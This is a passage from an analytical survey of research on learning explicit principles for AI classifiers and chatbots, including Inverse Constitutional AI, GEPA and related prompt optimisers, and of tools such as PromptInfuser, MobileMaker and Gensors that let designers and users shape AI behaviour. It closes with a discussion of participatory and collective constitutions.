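Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce duplicate or contradictory principles, and propose having the optimiser clean them up during training. Such principles may arise because the optimiser responds to one mistake at a time, with no record of earlier mistakes or explanations. It can therefore write a rule that is too specific or erase part of a useful one. The researchers suggest giving it batches of similar examples. They also found that the scorer tended to choose the positive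 label more often when the prompt described it first, which raised recall. They tested only two-way classification. Chatbot responses have no label to match, so learning principles for a chatbot would require another way to find mistakes.

### Learning principles from preferences

A chatbot's developer is more likely to have preferences, meaning pairs of replies marked to show which one somebody liked better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns these into principles, the reverse of Constitutional AI, which uses principles to make judgements. A model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The algorithm groups similar proposals and takes one from each group. The model then applies each principle separately to all the pairs. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and keeps those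 with the most correct choices minus incorrect ones.

Findeis and colleagues test each principle separately. This is the main change from ConstitutionalExperts, where a useless principle can survive inside a good prompt. A principle may still begin with one example, but it has to hold for many others. When they removed the testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

Language models already agree with most people's preferences, which makes it hard to show that the principles carry information. The team therefore reversed the labels in a dataset of human choices, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the better one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time. With a constitution learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of choices in a separate test set. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when given the same constitutions,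 so how well a learned constitution works also depends on the model using it.

The method can also reveal preferences that nobody would write down. A principle favouring replies that are "overly lengthy" matched 57% of the choices in a large set of chatbot comparisons. A developer who sees this principle in the list can delete it, whereas fine-tuning on the same choices would teach the model to write overly long replies without anyone deciding that it should. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Both warnings also apply to ConstitutionalExperts.

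### Later prompt optimisers

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent optimiser, went back to free-form prompts. It shows a model the record of whole runs, including its reasoning, tool use and any error messages, and has it rewrite the prompt in response. ConstitutionalExperts and ProTeGi keep the few prompts with the best overall scores (a beam search), which can leave them with variations on one idea. GEPA instead keeps prompts that are best on at least one validation case, unless another prompt makes them redundant, and chooses among these for the next edit. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this selection method raised the average score by 12.44 points, against 5.11 for beam search. GEPA keeps prompts that suit different cases during the search but returns a single prompt at the end, so it needs no clusters.

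GEPA also scored higher than a reinforcement learning method on average over six tasks (54.85 against 48.91), using about 3,900 runs of the system per task instead of 24,000. It is now a common point of reference. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a benchmark built on decisions of Germany's constitutional court, uses GEPA to improve an expert's prompt and treats the result as a guide to what current models can achieve.

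Two methods from 2026 return to lists of rules. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds, edits or removes one rule at a time, much as ConstitutionalExperts does, but it bases each change on the errors from a batch of documents and accepts the change only if the score on that batch improves. In tests on marking private information in legal, medical and financial texts, MAC beat GEPA in eight of nine settings. However, the team tested on only 16 documents per field and limited GEPA to 480 evaluations, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had used 1,839 to 7,051. The results still suggest that editing single rules works well on a small budget.

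*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with overlapping rules. Each rule has to make sense alone. A model adds an exception when a rule applies where it shouldn't, and writes a new rule when none covers a case. Because the classifier applies every rule separately, the algorithm can store the answers and work out how any combination of rules would perform without running the model again. It then picks at most eight rules, and a fixed priority among the labels settles conflicts.

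With GPT-4.1 mini as the classifier, these rulebooks tied with GEPA on contracts, did slightly better on peer reviews and did much better at predicting hospital readmissions (0.597 against 0.450). Part of the readmissions gap came from GEPA optimising plain accuracy on data where readmissions were rare, while the test weighted both outcomes equally. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the rulebooks did worse than simple step-by-step prompting on two of the three tasks.

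Zhou and colleagues also tried Liar, splitting the statements into lies and non-lies as in a 2018 paper that Petridis co-wrote, with "barely true" statements counted as lies. Their rulebook raised the average F1 of the two labels from 0.568 to 0.644, a clear gain on a task where the statement alone is often not enough to determine the label.

All these methods can have a model guess why a label is right. Petridis and colleagues suggest using a person's feedback instead, as ConstitutionMaker does, and think this might make learning more efficient or the classifier more accurate. GEPA can also use explanations that people attach to the training examples, although Agrawal and colleagues used automatic feedback in their benchmarks. A moderator's explanation would be most useful where several rules fit the labels equally well, because the labels alone don't show which rule the moderator meant.

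## Testing AI behaviour with users and giving them a say

Three of Petridis's projects let designers and users try out an AI system's behaviour early, while it is still easy to change. Designers of a new AI feature can't check a rule against existing examples, as a moderator with a thousand labelled comments can, because nobody has used the feature yet. They have to guess what people will type or photograph, and a rule that handles those guesses well may fail on real inputs.

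### PromptInfuser

Designers often mock up apps in Figma, a program for making screens that people can click through, but the text on those screens is fixed. If the app will use a language model, the designer writes the prompt in a separate editor and has to imagine how its output will look in the app. *PromptInfuser* (Petridis, Terry and Cai, 2023) connects the prompt to the mock-up with a Figma plug-in. The designer links some text fields to places in the prompt and others to parts of the model's answer, then adds a button that runs the prompt. In a mock-up of a music app, someone can type "hip hop" and "1990s", press "Go" and see a recommendation from the model.

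Fourteen professional designers mocked up a vacation search and a recipe search, spending half an hour on each. They used PromptInfuser for one and Figma with a separate prompt editor for the other. Thirteen preferred PromptInfuser. On seven-point scales, the designers rated its prototypes higher for communicating a product idea (6.21 against 4.64). They also rated it significantly higher for efficiency, closeness to the product they envisioned, and anticipating interface and technical problems. Ratings for anticipating unusual inputs did not differ significantly, perhaps because the designers still had to invent the inputs themselves.

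An example from the interviews shows why joining the two helped. One designer's recipe prompt was supposed to return two dishes but often returned three or four. In the prompt editor, the designer would probably have ignored the extra dishes and copied the right text into the mock-up. With PromptInfuser, the extra dishes ended up in the wrong text field, so the error was hard to miss.

Another designer typed "tastes like a memory" into the recipe search and got nonsense back. The designer replaced the open search box with fields for two ingredients and a flavour. This solved the problem by preventing such requests, but the model still handled them just as badly. Petridis and colleagues warn against designing too closely around one model's weaknesses, since a later model may not have them. Some designers also found it tiring to switch between the prompt and the layout, and wanted to get the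 prompt working on its own first.

### MobileMaker

For *In Situ AI Prototyping*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave working prototypes to other people. With their tool, MobileMaker, a designer assembles a simple phone app from inputs (such as a text box or the camera), a button or timer that runs a prompt, and a place for the model's output. The prompt has separate sections for instructions, principles and examples. The designer can also describe the app in a sentence and have a model generate a first version.

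Testers open the prototype on their phones, and if they dislike something, they can describe the change they want in ordinary language, such as "add a dropdown for music genre". A model classifies the request as a change to the prompt or to the structure of the app, then makes the change. The tester sees a summary, switches between the old and new versions, and decides whether to keep the revision. They can then send it to the designer along with the input they tried it on.

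Sixteen employees of a large technology company tested two apps, one that makes a playlist from a photo and one that suggests ideas for videos. Each tested one app with MobileMaker while walking around in and near their offices. For the other, they clicked through a Figma mock-up at a desktop computer, then found pictures online and ran them through the prompt in an editor, where they could also change the prompt. They rated MobileMaker as more enjoyable (6.12 against 4.75 on a seven-point scale) and much closer to using the real app (5.88 against 3.31). Their ratings did not differ significantly for how easily they came up with feedback, how well they could communicate changes or how actionable their feedback was.

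The photos people took on their phones were messier than the ones they found online, and the designers had not settled whether a playlist should match the object in the picture or the mood of the scene. One tester photographed a carton of milk and expected music for a coffee shop, but the app suggested songs with titles related to milk, including Prince's "Cream". A tester added a menu for choosing between object and mood. People searching online rarely ran into this ambiguity, because they started with something in mind and picked a picture that fitted it.

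Testers could also find out that they didn't want what they had asked for. One had the video app write a full script for each idea, then found the scripts overwhelming on a phone. The tester thought that on a desktop they would probably have requested the feature without realising this. ConstitutionMaker's rewind button offers a similar check, but in that tool the person writing the rule also makes up the test conversation.

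#### Participation within the tool's limits

Testers felt they were helping to build the app. One compared revising it to climbing stairs towards a better version, whereas changing the prompt in the editor had felt like commenting on the output of an app that stayed the same. Another preferred seeing a suggestion in action to describing a frustration and hoping somebody would fix it.

But many testers also felt restricted to changes that MobileMaker could make. They asked for menus, text boxes and different output, which they could try immediately. With the Figma mock-up, they more often proposed larger changes. One suggested building the video app into existing social media platforms and having it write captions. They could have proposed such changes while using MobileMaker too, but a request is more rewarding when it produces a new version in seconds. Petridis and colleagues suggest using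 Figma for early ideas and MobileMaker for refining an app. They also propose making MobileMaker's prototypes look more like rough sketches and offering several versions of each revision, so that testers don't treat the first one as final.

The study can't show how much of this narrowing came from the ability to revise. The MobileMaker condition also had a working app, a phone and real surroundings, and any of these could have kept people's attention on details. Testing a version of MobileMaker without the revision feature would have separated these explanations. The team also did not report how many small and large suggestions people made with each tool. The narrowing is still plausible, since testers described it themselves. It matters for anyone who uses such a tool to consult users, because people may be satisfied with their part in the process without having questioned whether the app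 should exist in that form.

The designers also kept the final decision. The team showed the testers' revisions to the two designers who had come up with the apps. One called a working revision "a more convincing form of feedback" than a vague request, which is easy to dismiss. The designers wanted MobileMaker to group the revisions by theme and count how often each came up. The counts would help them persuade colleagues, but would also favour common requests over rare but serious ones.

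### Gensors

When a system follows several rules at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a bad result. *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for home cameras. The paper lists Petridis and its first author, Michael Xieyang Liu, as equal contributors.

A parent might ask Gensors to "tell me if my toddler might damage something". Gensors suggests criteria, such as whether fragile objects are in view, and the parent can edit them or add others. Every few seconds, a fast model checks each criterion separately against recent images and gives a result with a short explanation. A stronger model then combines the results into a verdict, unless the parent chooses a fixed rule that requires all the criteria, or at least one, to be met. Gensors also suggests ways to test each criterion, and can propose new criteria by comparing images the parent has sorted into two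 groups.

Liu and colleagues contrast this with ConstitutionMaker's single prompt, where users can't easily see how well each principle works, and editing one may change how the model treats another.

Twelve people each built two sensors, one for a cluttered desk and one for dangers to a toddler. They used Gensors for one sensor and a single editable prompt for the other. On seven-point scales, they rated Gensors higher for control (6.26 against 4.5), for understanding what the model could detect (6.08 against 4.17) and for working out and communicating their requirements (6.42 against 4.17). They also rated it higher for testing the sensor, but that difference was not statistically significant.

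One participant, using the single prompt, wanted the toddler sensor to detect objects that might fall. He balanced a board on the edge of a bed and asked for longer explanations, but the model kept classifying the room as safe without mentioning the board, and he couldn't tell whether it was checking for falling objects. With Gensors, another participant switched off every criterion except the number of objects on his desk. The model counted more than eight but still didn't classify the desk as cluttered, so he specified that more than four objects meant clutter and moved on to the next criterion.

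The suggested criteria reminded many participants of dangers they had forgotten, such as uncovered electrical outlets. But one participant thought they were "too easy to say yes to" and might keep people from thinking about their own preferences. ConstitutionMaker's suggested rationales raise the same concern. Suggestions could also be wrong. When one participant compared images of her bedroom, the model proposed checking whether the toilet lid was closed, although there was no toilet in the room.

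Nobody measured whether the finished sensors were more accurate, which would have required comparing their results with people's labels for the same images. The criteria are also less independent than they look. Unless the user picks a fixed rule, the second model weighs them against one another, so editing one can change the result in unexpected ways. The method is also hard to transfer to chatbots, because a chatbot has to follow all its rules in a single reply, whereas a camera system can answer each question about an image separately. A designer could check the reply against each rule afterwards, which would show what went wrong but would not make the model follow the rules.

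### The review of bidirectional alignment

These tools rest on the assumption that people work out what they want partly by using a system. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue for a broader version of this idea in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with people's goals and values. Hua Shen of the University of Michigan led the project, and Petridis was one of 24 authors. According to the appendix on contributions, he helped select and code papers, contributed ideas to the analysis of interaction and to the section on future work, and helped write about how people perceive and understand AI. The review's overall argument therefore can't be credited to him personally.

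The team began with 34,213 papers, mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136, and the team then kept 411 that bore on its research questions. The resulting framework has two directions, each with two questions:

| Direction | Questions |
|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans | Which values do researchers study, and how do people specify them? How can developers build those values into AI? |
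| Aligning humans to AI | How do people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? How do people and society change their behaviour in response to it? |

Shen and colleagues found that machine-learning and language-processing researchers mostly learn what people want from ratings and rankings, which they use to train models. Human-computer interaction researchers study a wider range of signals, including sketches and location, but usually to understand people's behaviour. AI developers make little use of these signals. Shen and colleagues also found few papers on customising a model interactively or after training, as ConstitutionMaker does.

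The review cites three of Petridis's own papers as examples: ConstitutionMaker for stating values as explicit principles, AngleKindling for helping people make sense of AI, and ConstitutionalExperts for simulated human feedback. The last category fits the paper's explanations of mistakes, which a model writes, but the labels in its datasets are not simulated.

The review found little research on interactive customisation, but some may exist in areas it left out. The reviewers drew mainly on computing conferences and concentrated on English and on text models. They excluded studies of mobile, voice, game and physical interaction, as well as work on accessibility. MobileMaker would have been excluded as a mobile study, and Gensors, which interprets camera images, does not fit the focus on text. These omissions have less effect on the contrast between the two fields' methods, because it compares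 papers within the collection.

#### Who has to adapt?

One could object that "aligning humans to AI" makes users responsible for a product's faults. The developer of an unreliable system could offer a course on using it carefully instead of fixing it. In a small example of this, users of PromptInfuser's recipe search had to fit their requests into three boxes because the model handled open requests badly.

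Shen and colleagues want users to be able to understand AI, criticise it and intervene when it does something risky. They argue that some harms appear only when people use a system, and cite a study in which explanations that developers considered effective did not help people spot the AI's errors. They also argue that using AI changes what people want from it. For example, writers who worked with an AI assistant changed how they wrote and then needed different things from the next assistant. A developer who sets the goals only once, before release, will miss both kinds of problem.

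This is a good reason to study how people adapt, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The second direction includes teaching people to criticise AI, which gives them more power over it, and adjusting their expectations when a system is not aligned with them. Lower trust in an unreliable system protects its users, but it also makes it easier for the developer to leave the fault unfixed. The framework calls for equal emphasis on both directions but gives no rule for deciding whether the system or the user should change in a particular case.

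*Co-Alignment* (2025) describes a training method in which an AI system and its partner adapt to each other, with a mathematical limit on how far their behaviour may shift. In tests with simulated partners instead of people, the method improved joint performance by 46%. The paper acknowledges that the limit doesn't settle how much influence an AI system should have on human thinking.

The review later became a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the framework and the review of over 400 papers but puts the argument first. *Position* calls on researchers to define "alignment" explicitly and to take account of how people and AI change each other. Its 21 authors include Petridis but no longer include Ziqiao Ma, Sushrita Rakshit or Rada Mihalcea.

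### One person's rules and shared rules

Participatory alignment means giving the people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, a say in how it behaves. This is fairly simple when someone customises a chatbot for their own use, because they can ask for short answers and later change their mind without consulting anyone else. It is harder when a chatbot serves a whole city. A rule that one resident likes may make the chatbot worse for another, and asking residents what they want doesn't settle which rule it should follow.

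The ConstitutionMaker paper proposes handling conflicts between principles with pairwise checks and a diagram, both of which could also help a group of writers. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for 20 principles to 4,950 for 100, but a model can check that many. A more serious weakness is that pairwise checks would miss conflicts that arise only when three or more principles are combined. Suppose a chatbot must name three hotels, give a reason for each hotel it names, and use fewer than 20 words. It can meet any two of these requirements (the last two by naming only one hotel), but probably not all three.

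With the diagram, two writers could see when their rules apply in different situations and don't really conflict. If they want different responses in the same situation, the diagram would show the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide it. PAIR's Model Alignment library can delete a contradicted principle, which would let whoever gave feedback last erase someone else's rule.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot and add their own. The participants were chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. They voted on Polis, an online platform that finds groups of people who vote alike. Anthropic selected statements with broad support across the groups, merged similar ones, rewrote them as principles and trained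 a model on the result. About half of the content of this public constitution overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

This procedure specifies who takes part and how much agreement a rule needs, which ConstitutionMaker leaves open. But it mostly handles disagreement by leaving out the disputed rules. For example, the groups split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the constitution includes neither position. A model trained on it will still face such questions, and its behaviour will depend on the other principles and the rest of its training.

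Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in *Beyond Preferences*, combines principles based on people's written reasons with others based on their general statements about how they want AI to behave. People preferred the resulting constitution to one made with Inverse Constitutional AI, both for their own use and for governing AI more widely. Collecting reasons is close to what ConstitutionMaker does with critiques, so a group could plausibly use Petridis's tool to gather material for such a constitution. Someone would still have to decide whose reasons to collect and how much weight to give a reason that few people share.

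Participants may represent the public well and still have no authority over the outcome. Anthropic designed the public experiment and remained free to ignore its result. It later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. MobileMaker's testers could similarly send in a revision but could not make the designer accept it. A company may have good reasons to keep a veto, for instance over illegal or dangerous rules. But people can judge whether it uses the veto fairly only if it tells them which proposals it rejected and why.

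Petridis's tools also give a say only to people who use or test the system. The 2024 review counts people affected by an AI system as stakeholders even if they never use it. In the study that preceded Gensors, one idea for a home camera was "let me know if my landlord is at the door". The tenant could write and test every criterion for recognising the landlord, and the landlord would have no say in any of them.
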